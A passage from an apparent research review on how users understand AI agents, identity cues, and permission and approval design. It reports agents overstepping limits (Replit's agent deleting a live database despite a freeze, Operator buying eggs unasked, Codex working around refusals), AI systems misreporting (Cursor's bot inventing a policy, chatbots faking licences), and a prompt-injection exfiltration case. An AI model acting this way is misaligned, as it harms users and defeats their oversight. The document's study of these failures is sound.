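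The most surprising result was that 20 of the 21 participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five had them about ChatGPT. Earlier privacy research had generally found that people trust a company's own services more than an outside company's. Wang and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT was easier to understand because it displayed the Expedia logo, which people recognised. Gemini also displayed an icon, for Google Hotels, but most participants overlooked it because they thought of it as part of Google.

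Mental models cannot fully explain why participants worried, however. Nine participants held the "Agent" model of both products, yet eight of them were worried about Gemini and only three about ChatGPT. This may be partly because Gemini appeared to complete the booking itself, whereas ChatGPT provided a link and left the user to finish on Expedia's site. The information each product requested may also have mattered, since six participants said ChatGPT didn't need a privacy notice because it had not asked them for anything sensitive. Expedia is also well known, and people might have felt differently about an obscure company.

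Greater trust did not mean greater accuracy. Wang and colleagues believe all four models are incomplete or inaccurate, since several companies may hold data at different points. Everyone's model of ChatGPT left out its maker, OpenAI. The logo may have helped people recognise one party while they overlooked another. A user who leaves OpenAI out has no reason to look there for a copy of their data.

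The sample was small, all the participants were in the United States, and the study covered only one kind of task. Both products have changed a great deal since. The drawings were about where information went, so they don't show whether people knew how to stop a booking.

### What novices think an agent is doing

*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, began by reviewing how companies advertised 102 products marketed as AI agents. It sorted the advertised uses into operating other software, creating things such as slides or websites, and research and advice. The products varied widely and included recommendation tools that hardly act on anything, so someone who learned what an "agent" is from one product could be badly wrong about the next. The review did not test whether the products worked as advertised.

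They then watched 31 people use two agents that could operate a browser, OpenAI's Operator and a rival called Manus. In an hour-long video call, each person attempted two of three tasks: planning a holiday, making slides, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. The participants thought aloud, and the interviewer regularly asked what they thought was happening and what they expected next.

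When Operator needed to use Google Slides, it repeatedly asked users to press "Take Over", sign in and hand control back. Some thought it was asking them to make the slides themselves. One complained: "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me." The control worked, but its name gave these users the wrong idea of what it was for. Other participants worried that sending Manus a message while it was working would derail it or lose its progress, although Manus invited such messages. A user who believes this may watch a mistake happen without sending the message that could correct it.

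People also misjudged how much of a request the agent would take on. Some broke the job into steps and typed only the first, expecting to give the rest later, but the agent treated that step as the whole task.

Many users did not notice when Operator had failed, which is the most worrying finding for oversight. Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator generally froze without displaying an error message. One participant said, "I didn't realize it was failing." Some blamed the website, others the security settings on their own computer, and others themselves. Better knowledge of agents might have helped them guess the cause, but the missing error message was a defect in the product.

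The participants still liked the agents. After planning a holiday with Operator, they gave it an average of 88.8 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. A company that relied on satisfaction scores would therefore miss most of these misunderstandings.

Shome and colleagues had good reason to choose participants who were all new to agents, but this limits what the study can show. Some mistakes may disappear with a few weeks' practice. Most of the participants often used other generative AI tools, and all were in the United States. The tasks were deliberately simple, and the study covered only two products, one of which OpenAI has since merged into another. The interviewer's questions may also have made people more alert than they would have been alone. If so, failures go unnoticed more often than the study suggests.

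### What users want to know about an agent's reach

In the Apple study *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined nine agents, drew up a list of design considerations and showed it to eight people who work on AI or user experience. Their first list had no heading for users' mental models, but the final version has one, which covers what the agent can do, how well the user understands the interface the agent is working in, which parts of the computer the agent can reach, and what risks it brings.

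They then asked 20 people to use an agent that was really a researcher in another room. Participants typed requests and watched the mouse move on a holiday-rental site or a shopping site. This method, called Wizard of Oz, lets researchers stage the failures they want to study. The simulated agent got stuck in a loop, chose the wrong option, and reached the point of making a payment or contacting someone.

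Participants wanted to know and control what the agent could access. One compared this to a phone app asking for access to folders and contacts. Another, clearly thinking in terms of software layers, wanted a separate permission request whenever an agent moved from the browser to another application or to the operating system.

Participants also used what they saw on screen to judge how thorough the agent had been. One explained that watching it scroll through a list of rentals would show that it had looked at only six. A final message saying the agent had found the best rental would leave the user to assume it had checked them all.

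Many participants pressed the interrupt button when the agent made a mistake or got stuck, usually because they wanted to give it a new instruction. One pointed out that the button would not be enough if the user wasn't watching. The study can't show whether people understand what a stop button leaves running, because the button interrupted a person moving a mouse, and there were no scheduled jobs or remote sessions that could have kept running.

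The sample is also unusual. All 20 participants worked at the same technology company as the researchers, 14 of them were engineers, and all had at least seen or read about such agents. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this group was unusually comfortable with technology and may have given answers that they thought the researchers wanted. Their requests are useful to designers but are weak evidence of what the public believes, because an engineer who asks for a permission at the edge of the browser already knows that the browser has an edge.

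### How builders picture several agents at once

Some systems divide a job among several agents, which makes it even harder to know what is acting. Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, interviewed 13 Microsoft employees who both built and used such systems. They asked each person to describe multi-agent AI and explain how they used it.

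Participants most often pictured the agents as a team of experts, such as a product manager and an engineer, each with their own skills. Others compared the agents to software components that take an input and return a predictable output. One participant gave three more metaphors, which may not be common: a building site with different trades, a personal shopper who deals with many shops, and a business with a front office and a back office.

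Each picture encourages different expectations, some of them wrong. Participants reported that one agent's error could feed into the next agent's work and grow, and that agents sometimes went round in unproductive loops until a person noticed. Users who picture the agents as a good team may wrongly expect them to notice one another's mistakes. The comparison with software components is misleading because the agents' output was often unpredictable. The front and back office is perhaps the most useful picture for a supervisor because it shows that much of the work happens out of sight.

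Naik and colleagues also used the interview transcripts to draw a map of each participant's beliefs. The maps are therefore what Norman called C(M(*t*)), the researcher's account of a user's model, and the participants might have drawn them differently.

The researchers wanted to include people outside Microsoft, but they contacted 18, received one reply and left that person out. The remaining participants had at least intermediate knowledge of multi-agent AI and described prototypes and internal tools, so the study cannot show how ordinary customers, who are likely to know less, would understand a finished product. A user's metaphor for the system also doesn't show what they would predict it to do. For example, a user who pictures a team of experts may not know whether stopping the agent they are talking to also stops the others.

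## Showing which layer is speaking or acting

A user can understand a computer's layers in general and still be wrong about which one they are dealing with. Suppose someone knows that a web page is separate from the operating system, and that only the operating system should receive their Windows password. When a password window appears, this knowledge helps only if they can tell which of the two drew it. For that they depend on identity cues, the signs in an interface that show which layer or party is speaking or acting. Most identity cues are just pictures, words or sounds, so any layer that can produce those can copy the cues.

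In *Trusted Paths for Browsers*, Ye, Smith and Anthony (2005) described building a web page that looked and behaved like an entire browser window. They tried to paint over the real address bar but failed, and switching off only some of the browser's bars left a visible gap or triggered a security alarm. So they switched off all the bars and put pictures of them in the same places. The fake buttons changed when the mouse passed over them. The page also had a fake lock icon, which browsers used to show an encrypted connection to a server whose identity they had checked. In the Netscape version, clicking the security button opened a forged certificate.

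The browser followed its own rules and displayed an ordinary picture that looked like its lock icon. Some listeners correctly objected that a distant server cannot make a browser display the real icon, but the attack didn't need it. Browser makers have since restricted what a page can hide, but a page can still draw a convincing window inside its own area.

### The trusted path

A trusted path is a channel between the user and one layer that no other layer can imitate or intercept. It must let users know that a request is genuine and prevent anyone else from reading their answer.

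Security engineers call a key combination that only the operating system can respond to a secure attention sequence. The best-known example is Ctrl-Alt-Delete on Windows. Windows receives every key press first and normally passes it to the program in use, but it doesn't pass on this combination. A web page that draws a perfect copy of the Windows login screen therefore can't respond to Ctrl-Alt-Delete, and whatever appears after the user presses those keys comes from Windows.

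The secure attention sequence protects users only if they remember to press it. An attacker can bypass it by showing a fake password window when they haven't. *Operating System Framed in Case of Mistaken Identity* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2012) pointed out that Windows did not tell people to withhold their password unless they had pressed the keys first, and that legitimate programs such as Outlook often asked for it without them. People who regularly type their password into windows they can't check will probably type it into a fake one too.

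### Web pages that imitated the operating system

Bravo-Lillo and colleagues measured how often this happens. They paid 504 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, one dollar each to review three online games. The first two games were real, but the researchers secretly ran the third site, where a page displayed a notice that the game needed extra software from Microsoft or Apple. Within seconds, the page drew a copy of an operating-system window over its own content, with fields for the user name and password of the participant's computer.

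The researchers randomly assigned people to versions that suited their operating system. Some versions had no working cancel button, which made no significant difference. One version told people to verify that Microsoft was the software's publisher. This was sensible advice, but the fake window displayed Microsoft's name.

The researchers could not test the passwords without breaking into people's computers, so they asked participants whether the passwords were real. Those who said no then had to say whether the researchers could collect what they had typed, which gave anyone who had lied a reason to be honest. Of the 142 people who typed something, 95 admitted it was real. Another nine denied it but refused to let the researchers collect it.

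| Fake window | Participants | Admitted giving a genuine password |
|---|---|---|
| Windows permission to install software | 192 | 57 (30%) |
| Windows sign-in, after a request to maximise the browser | 93 | 17 (18%) |
| Windows sign-in, with no such request | 26 | 9 (35%) |
| Mac password window, after a description of the software | 101 | 8 (8%) |
| Mac password window alone | 92 | 4 (4%) |

The researchers put more work into the Windows copies and asked the two groups to install different software, so the lower Mac figures don't show that Mac users are more careful. In a follow-up with 199 people that used one of the most effective Windows copies, 41 (21%) gave a genuine password.

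The researchers asked 356 of the people who refused for their reasons, and each could give several. Of these, 173 (49%) ticked the statement that the window was trying to steal their password. More of them, 209, worried that the software itself would harm their computer or steal information. About half did not know which user name and password to enter, and 80 didn't want new software. Roughly half of the refusers gave no sign of having recognised the trick. One explained, "If I had known the password, I probably would have entered it."

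A few people found ways to check the password window. One Mac user pressed the key that spreads out all open windows and saw that the password window existed only inside the browser. Others noticed that it was off-centre or that the user name was missing. Few people would think of these checks while trying to play a game.

Windows identified a genuine installation window by dimming the rest of the screen. The researchers left the dimming out of their fake window, and 57 people still typed their real passwords. This kind of cue protects users only if they notice when it is missing.

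The experiment may overstate the danger, because participants had seen a university's name at the start and might have assumed that researchers would not send them anywhere unsafe. In one set of real attacks that the study cites, 7.7% of people who saw a fake virus scan started the download. But the experiment may also understate the danger, because a criminal could use a more convincing pretext than a missing game plug-in and would not have misspelt Microsoft's field labels.

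### Cues that disappear

Browser makers and banks have tried to give users better cues. In the 2007 study *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Stuart Schechter and colleagues tested two cues that a site is genuine by removing them while 67 bank customers did ordinary online banking. They first removed the browser's indications of a secure connection, and nobody withheld a password. Then they removed a picture that each customer had chosen earlier and that the bank was supposed to display before every login. Of the 25 people using their own accounts, 23 still entered their passwords.

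The bank showed each customer a picture that served as a shared secret. In principle, this was a strong cue because an impostor would not know which picture to show. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues explain that researchers got around it by replacing the picture with a maintenance notice, which an attacker could also do. To recognize the trick, customers would have had to know that no excuse for a missing picture was acceptable.

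Bravo-Lillo and colleagues suggest combining a key sequence with a secret picture, so that users press the keys and then expect to see it. They also warn that a laboratory experiment can't prove such a ritual works, because the ritual depends on habits that take months to develop. Even a good ritual would fail if programs kept asking for passwords without it.

### One voice for every company

A screen has edges and logos that can help users tell whose software they are using, but a voice assistant may have only a single voice and a light. Major, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when many companies share one voice in *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?*. At the time, Amazon's Alexa offered more than 47,000 "skills", or functions from outside developers, alongside Amazon's built-in functions. Outside skills normally used the same voice as Amazon's own software, and neither sound nor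 light indicated when the user moved from one to the other.

The survey had 237 participants, 103 from a university student population and 134 from Mechanical Turk, including both people who owned an Alexa device and people who did not. Before explaining what a skill was, the researchers asked whether Amazon programmed everything Alexa says, and 62.4% thought so. They also played a video in which Alexa offers a bedtime story and asks for the user's name. The request came from an outside skill, so both its developer and Amazon could learn the name, but 41.4% of participants believed that only Amazon would know it.

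The researchers then explained the difference between Amazon's functions and outside skills, but people mostly couldn't apply it when tested. In one video, a user asked Alexa to turn on parental controls and Alexa asked for confirmation. Only 3.0% recognised this as an outside skill, which the researchers had built to look like a setting. The researchers had also recorded a fake message telling the user that the device had lost its Wi-Fi connection and to hold down a button to reconnect. Holding the button would have reset the device, but 88.6% believed it was a genuine system message.

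Participants often judged a message by whether it made sense. One reasoned that Alexa needs Wi-Fi, so a message about Wi-Fi must be real. Others thought it sounded official, or insisted they had heard it before, although the researchers had made it up. By contrast, 79.7% recognised a *Jeopardy* quiz as an outside skill, possibly because it opened with the voice of the show's host, Alex Trebek.

Frequent users sometimes did worse than participants overall. Major and colleagues looked separately at 41 people who had owned an Alexa for at least a year and used it several times a day. Only 22.0% of them recognised that a baseball-scores function came from outside Amazon, against 33.3% of all participants, and 56.1% wrongly thought that only Amazon would learn Benji's name. But 65.9% correctly answered that only Amazon knew what a user had added to an Amazon shopping cart, against 46.8% overall.

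The survey did not test the cause, but the simplest explanation is that frequent users had learned to answer "Amazon". Using Alexa often would not have corrected them, because the outside skills sounded the same and nothing went visibly wrong when people mistook them for Amazon's. The group is also small, and about five more correct answers would have brought it up to the overall score on baseball.

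In February 2025, Amazon announced Alexa+, a rebuilt assistant that is based on language models and can order and book through other companies. The survey's percentages describe Alexa as it was in 2019 and can't be used as a measure of Alexa+. The survey's question matters more now, because users have more reason to care whom they are dealing with when an assistant can buy things.

### How software marks an agent's actions

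With an agent, the user needs to know who is speaking and who is clicking. Chrome marks the agent's activity in several ways. When its auto browse feature launched in January 2026, Gemini worked in a new tab with a badge showing a cursor and a sparkle (9to5Google, 2026). The tab also had a glow around it, a note at the top right of the window showed that auto browse was active, and a side panel listed the steps. Anthropic puts the tabs that Claude opens in Chrome into a separate group with its own colour.

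OpenAI's Atlas browser showed a "take control" button and a red "stop" button while its agent was acting, according to Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025). OpenAI said at the launch that the agent would pause on sensitive sites, such as banks, to make sure the user was watching.

Microsoft planned to show agents as icons on the Windows taskbar, Windows Central reported in *Windows 11's Taskbar and search box is about to get an agentic upgrade*. Agents and users have separate accounts, so Windows can already distinguish them, but its shutdown warning about "someone else" did not mention an agent.

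Markers can also help users check afterwards what an agent did. According to Google, Chrome keeps the sites that Gemini visits in the ordinary browsing history, with an icon beside each. When OpenAI launched Atlas, it left the pages the agent visited out of the history, as Willison noted. That kept the user's own history tidy, but a user who later found an unfamiliar order could not use the history to find the page where the agent had placed it.

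Some of these markers are ambiguous. A glow around a Chrome tab meant that Gemini was acting in it. According to Google's *Go Live with Gemini in Chrome*, the voice mode, Gemini Live, uses glowing page edges and a glowing underline on the tab to show that Gemini is using the page to answer questions. A user who has learned from voice mode that a glow is harmless may pay too little attention when an agent is filling in a form.

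The markers also differ in how easily a web page could forge them. A page controls its own area, so it can draw a glow along the edges or a panel that looks like an agent's. It can also set its title and the small icon in its tab, but it can't add an entry to the Windows taskbar or change the colour of a tab group. Anything important, such as a request to approve a payment, is safest shown where pages can't draw. Users also have to know that requests anywhere else are suspect, and the password experiment suggests that many won't.

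### Whether users notice

Companies have introduced these markers faster than anyone has tested them. There seems to be no published experiment in which researchers gave some users a marked agent and others an unmarked one, then compared how often each group knew who was acting. The available evidence comes from studies with other aims.

In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, 14 people tried a tool for designing agent interfaces and ran their designs in a browser. Seven lost track of whether the agent was running, and seven missed actions it performed quickly. Their task was to think about how an interface should present an agent, so ordinary users focused on something else might well do worse. However, the tool was a research prototype, and its displays differed from those in Chrome or Windows.

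In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on pages containing dark patterns, which are designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the pattern when supervising the agent. But they concentrated on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page. They also had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and 13 participants said they had to infer why it had made its choices.

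A brighter marker, such as a prominent glow, may show users that the agent is acting but draw their eyes away from a fake message elsewhere on the page. It also doesn't show why the agent is acting or whose instructions it is following, so it looks the same when a malicious page has taken over the agent.

### A genuine channel with a false message

A trusted path guarantees where a message comes from, but not that the message is true or that its sender had the authority to say it.

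In April 2025, customers of Cursor, an AI programming tool, were logged out when they switched between devices. One wrote to customer support and received an email from "Sam", an AI support agent. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the email said the logouts were expected under a new login policy. According to eWeek, it called the limit of one device per subscription "a core security feature". Sam had made up the policy, and Cursor was investigating a bug that logged people out.

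The story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, where some customers reported cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of the founders, denied on Reddit that the policy existed, acknowledged the bot's mistake and apologised.

The email really came from Cursor's support service, so a cautious customer who checked the sender would have been more confident in the false answer. Wang and colleagues count this among their 88 incidents of unclear agent role.

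Customers wrongly believed that a person had replied, because of the human name, and that the reply stated company policy, because it came through the official channel. Labelling Sam as an AI would have corrected the first belief but perhaps not the second, because a company's support agent still appears to speak for the company when it is labelled. Cursor could have addressed the second belief by having the agent link to the written policy it was relying on, or by keeping it from announcing policies.

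An agent's statements about itself are poor identity cues for the same reason. Wang and colleagues describe therapy chatbots on Meta's AI Studio that claimed to be licensed and invented licence numbers. Snapchat's My AI told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's. A language model can produce a statement about its own access whether or not the statement is true. The software around the model can read the actual permissions, so it should show users what the agent is and what it can access.

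### The argument over hiding boundaries

People easily confuse layers, but designers have good reasons not to display every boundary between them. Most people asking for a bedtime story don't care whose server holds it, and would soon tire of a spoken notice before each one. Major and colleagues considered a chime, a second voice and new light colours to mark Alexa's third-party skills, but acknowledged that sounds could be distracting and that the light already had 12 patterns to remember. Amazon wanted users not to notice when a conversation moved from one skill to another.

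Designers had a related argument in 1997, when Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab at two conferences. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, in which users see the things they are working on and change them directly, as when they drag a file into a folder. He argued that people want to predict what the computer will do and feel in control of it, and that they should remain responsible for the result. For complicated tasks, he therefore favored better displays that let people see a lot of information and narrow it down themselves.

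Maes replied that people could not go on doing everything by hand, because computers had reached users with little training and there was far more information than anyone could look through. Maes argued that people would have to delegate some work to software agents that learned their habits and acted for them in the background. But Maes did not want agents to replace direct manipulation, and held that users must be able to understand and control their agents.

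Shneiderman and Maes therefore agreed more than their debate's reputation suggests. They disagreed about how much people should delegate, but both wanted users to be able to understand what the computer was doing. Today's products have largely followed Maes on delegation. Chrome's "Take over task" button follows Shneiderman in a small way, by letting the user go back to working on the page directly.

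Neither position is enough to decide which boundaries to show. The case for a seamless product is strongest while the product works, which is mostly when designers watch people use it. The password windows show the risk of relying on that case. Participants had seen genuine requests appear over other windows for years, so one over a game looked normal. By the time a request's origin mattered, they had no habit of checking it.

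It is reasonable to show users a boundary between layers only when knowing about it would change what they do next, which is consistent with Kieras and Bovair's findings. Someone whose agent is comparing hotels does not need to know which process draws the page. But if a box asking for card details appears partway through, they need to know whether it came from the agent, the hotel or an advertisement, because they should respond to only one or two of those.

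## Setting permissions and asking for approval

A user who knows that a request really comes from the agent still has to decide whether to allow it. They can allow or refuse each action before it happens, in response to an approval prompt, or decide on a whole plan at once. They can also set a standing rule in advance for a class of actions, such as spending money, or leave the decision to another AI model. A standing rule can allow the actions, refuse them, or require the agent to ask first.

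| Arrangement | What the user decides | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Whether one step may go ahead | People stop reading the prompts |
| Approving a plan | Whether the proposed approach is right | The agent departs from the plan, or a step does more than the plan suggested |
| Setting standing rules | What the agent may do in general | One class contains both wanted and unwanted actions |
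| Review by a model | Very little, since the model allows or blocks most actions | The model lets some harmful actions through |

Most products mix these. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a model reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that standing rules apply first, and these let the agent read files and edit those inside its project without review. The model reviews only the remaining actions, such as shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and changes elsewhere on the computer. A user who believes the model checks everything is therefore wrong about much of the agent's routine work.

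### Typed rules and enforced rules

A standing rule can be a setting that software enforces or only an instruction typed to the agent. One customer of Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs software from plain-language requests, relied on a typed instruction.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was using Replit's agent under a declared "code and action freeze". An instruction file also barred the agent from changing anything without explicit permission, as heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported. The agent ran a database command anyway. The command deleted live records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

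The configuration explains the damage well enough without the panic that the agent claimed in its later apology. At the time, Replit used one database for previews, testing and the live product, so an agent that was supposed to be experimenting could reach real data. The freeze was only text, which the model could read and disregard. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's complaint that nothing could enforce a freeze in such a product. The agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted that complaint.

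Better understanding might have led Lemkin to keep valuable records out of the application, but it would not have given him a freeze that worked. Replit had to change the product, and it began giving applications separate development and live databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database. The agent can still ignore an instruction, but any damage will now normally be limited to test data. SaaStr describes this restriction as a default, so a system description should also record who can change it.

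Even an enforced rule can fail if the software misjudges what the rule covers. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a program that sits between an agent and its tools and applies rules about consequences, such as never deleting anything. A language model reads each tool's name and description and labels what the tool can do. Ordinary code then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools in the blocked category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending doubtful cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The test deliberately included ambiguous tools, so everyday error rates could be lower. A rule about a particular folder or database is more dependable because it needs no such interpretation, but it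 is harder for a novice to write.

When a user refuses an agent's request, the agent often looks for another way to do the task. This is useful if the user objected only to the method. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permissions they give to agents and then surveyed 115. One interviewee had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, which eventually stopped asking and carried on working. The interviewee thought it had found a way around the refusals and could not tell whether the new method complied with them. Salerno and colleagues propose separate controls for refusing one action and for ruling out a whole approach. A user could then forbid an agent to open a password file or, more broadly, to do anything that needs the password.

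### What the user asked for and what the agent could do

An agent overreaches when it goes beyond what the user asked for. It can do this without exceeding its permissions, because permissions usually cover far more than one task.

In February 2025 the newspaper columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Fowler gave it an address and logins for grocery services, which it needed for the search. Operator then bought the eggs for a total of $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Operator* page. Fowler had asked for information, but the accounts Operator used to look up prices could also place orders.

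OpenAI had said in its launch announcement, which Futurism quoted, that Operator should ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order. OpenAI had also designed Operator to hand control back to the user when it got stuck, but this didn't happen because nothing blocked the purchase. In a statement to The Washington Post, OpenAI said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". It also promised to improve detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should ask.

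That wording suggests that the approval prompt depended at least partly on the model's own judgement. If so, OpenAI's safeguard was more like Lemkin's typed freeze than a control outside the model. Such a control would have held every payment until the user pressed a button, regardless of the model's judgement.

Programmers can also give an agent more access than its task needs. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Sometimes nobody deliberately chooses the wide permissions, as when an agent at Amazon inherited an engineer's permissions.

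### Approval fatigue

Computers asked people for permission long before agents did, and people mostly agreed without understanding the request. Android phones used to list an app's permissions before installing it. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that only 17% of participants paid attention to that list, and only 3% of those surveyed could answer three questions about what the permissions meant. Windows has long asked for consent before a program changes the system. *Do Windows Users Follow the Principle of Least Privilege?* (Motiee, Hawkey and Beznosov, 2010) found that 69% of its 45 participants did not use this mechanism correctly. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) cites evidence that people habitually accept consent boxes that resemble familiar boilerplate.

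An agent's approval prompts are harder to judge than a phone's list of permissions because the user has to work out both what a command would do and whether it is part of the task.

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when people have to approve many actions in a row. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so people are probably less careful than they suggest. One interviewee complained that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

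Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the product's permission prompts. An earlier account put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because an attentive user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, so they do push back on some requests. But the two rates are not a reliable measure of attention either, because users can disagree with a plan's approach, while a single command may give them nothing to disagree with.

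In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

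The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot be the main reason people missed dangerous commands. They missed about five in six even early in the session, when they had seen few prompts. Some testers may not have understood the command, and others may not have cared, since they were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. Showing fewer prompts would not by itself fix either problem.

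### An experiment with standing rules

Standing rules seem like a solution, because people can set them calmly, before an agent is waiting for an answer. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions, which included sorting an inbox and getting to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven were overreaches, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

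One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the user, including all seven overreaches. The standing-rules group chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

| | Approving each action | Review by a model | Standing rules |
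|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaches that went through | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 148 of 245 (60%) |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Seconds spent on decisions, including setting rules | 142 | 120 | 129 |

The standing rules gave the weakest protection, largely because most of them left the decision for later. Of the 140 rules the 35 people set, 114 were "ask me first". The group faced 245 overreaches, seven per person. Their "never" rules blocked 31 of these, and their "automatically" rules let 15 through. The other 199 triggered prompts, and people approved 133 of them. So people explicitly approved 90% of the overreaches that went through in this group.

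Participants had sensible reasons to choose "ask me first". No single rule about spending money could allow the $35 ride to the airport, which the task required, and also refuse the lounge pass. The "never" rules that people did set blocked 11 required actions. Broad categories explain only part of the choice, though. Both actions in the private-information category were overreaches, so "never" would have blocked nothing the task required, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose to be asked. They could not know in advance what requests would come.

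It is less clear why people with standing rules approved so many of the prompts they saw. Anyone who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts in it, so the people who did see them were those more inclined to say yes. That cannot explain the whole difference, because more overreaches went through even when the automatic blocks are included. People may have felt that setting the rules had already dealt with the serious risks, but the experiment did not test this.

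The comparison has other weaknesses. Yan added people to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, although the earlier participants alone gave a similar result. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the standing-rules group and the group that approved each action remained reliable. Participants' own money and files were not at stake. Participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control, despite the difference in protection.

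A user can reasonably approve an unrequested action if it is helpful, and in that case the approval prompt has worked as intended. Yan counted an action as an overreach if the task did not call for it, whether or not the participant wanted it. One overreach was phoning the airport to confirm the flight. All 31 participants whose rules triggered an approval request for this call approved it, as did more than 80% of each of the other groups.

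Other approvals are harder to defend. Of the 29 people whose rules triggered a request to permanently delete an old work timesheet, 17 approved it, although it had nothing to do with the trip. Some people also approved things they had earlier ruled out. In 56 cases, someone in the standing-rules group was asked to approve an overreach after answering "never" to a question about a similar action before the task. They approved it in 24 of those cases. They may have reconsidered when they saw the details or clicked without thinking, but the counts don't show which. Anyone evaluating an approval system should therefore record whether the user asked for an action and, separately, whether the user still wants it after learning what it did.

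Yan suggests that software could turn repeated choices into narrower rules, for example by offering to always allow messages to someone the user has often approved. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a preference. Yan's proposal includes asking the user to confirm the new rule, which helps, but a tired user may click through that prompt too.

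### What the prompt shows

Some approval requests look harmless even to an attentive person. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the detailed invoices into a file. Several steps later, the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor, and the file has an ordinary name. Nothing in the request shows that the file contains the details the user wanted to withhold.

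The study tested four kinds of prompt on 80 unpaid volunteers, with 20 people using each. Everyone made 12 decisions, six of them about requests that broke the user's instructions, for 960 decisions in all.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved (of 120) | Legitimate requests approved (of 120) | Median seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 | 110 | 16.3 |
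| The exact details, such as file and recipient | 52 | 108 | 23.4 |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 39 | 105 | 38.6 |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 29 | 103 | 33.2 |

For the invoices, the combined statement was that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. It did not cover whether this broke the user's instructions, so the reviewer still had to judge that.

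Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence reduced approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points compared with the plain log, after adjustment, but this gain is uncertain because the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The statement did not help when the violation depended on links across several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with each prompt.

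Better prompts also have drawbacks. Decisions took about twice as long as with the short description, and people refused 17 legitimate requests instead of 10. Half of the requests were unsafe, which would keep people alert. In ordinary use, unsafe requests are much rarer, and people who have just approved 50 harmless ones may not read a careful statement of the consequences.

Hossain and colleagues also let their monitoring software block suspicious actions itself. In tests with one agent, this cut the runs in which an unsafe action went ahead from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the agent completed 100 harmless tasks instead of 104. The two tests used different cases, so the rates are not directly comparable, but the result is a good reason to enforce whatever limits software can check.

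### How often to ask

An agent that asks for approval after every step saves its user little work, while one that asks only at the end may have to start again. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) calculate when to check by weighing the time each check takes against the time lost when a mistake is discovered late. The user then has to find the first wrong step and wait while the agent redoes everything after it.

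If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one error in *n* steps is 1 − *p*ⁿ. In one simulated task, an agent filled a shopping cart in eight steps, each with an 87.5% chance of success. The chance of at least one error was 23% after two steps and 66% after eight. A program works backwards from the end of the task to place checks where they minimise the expected total time.

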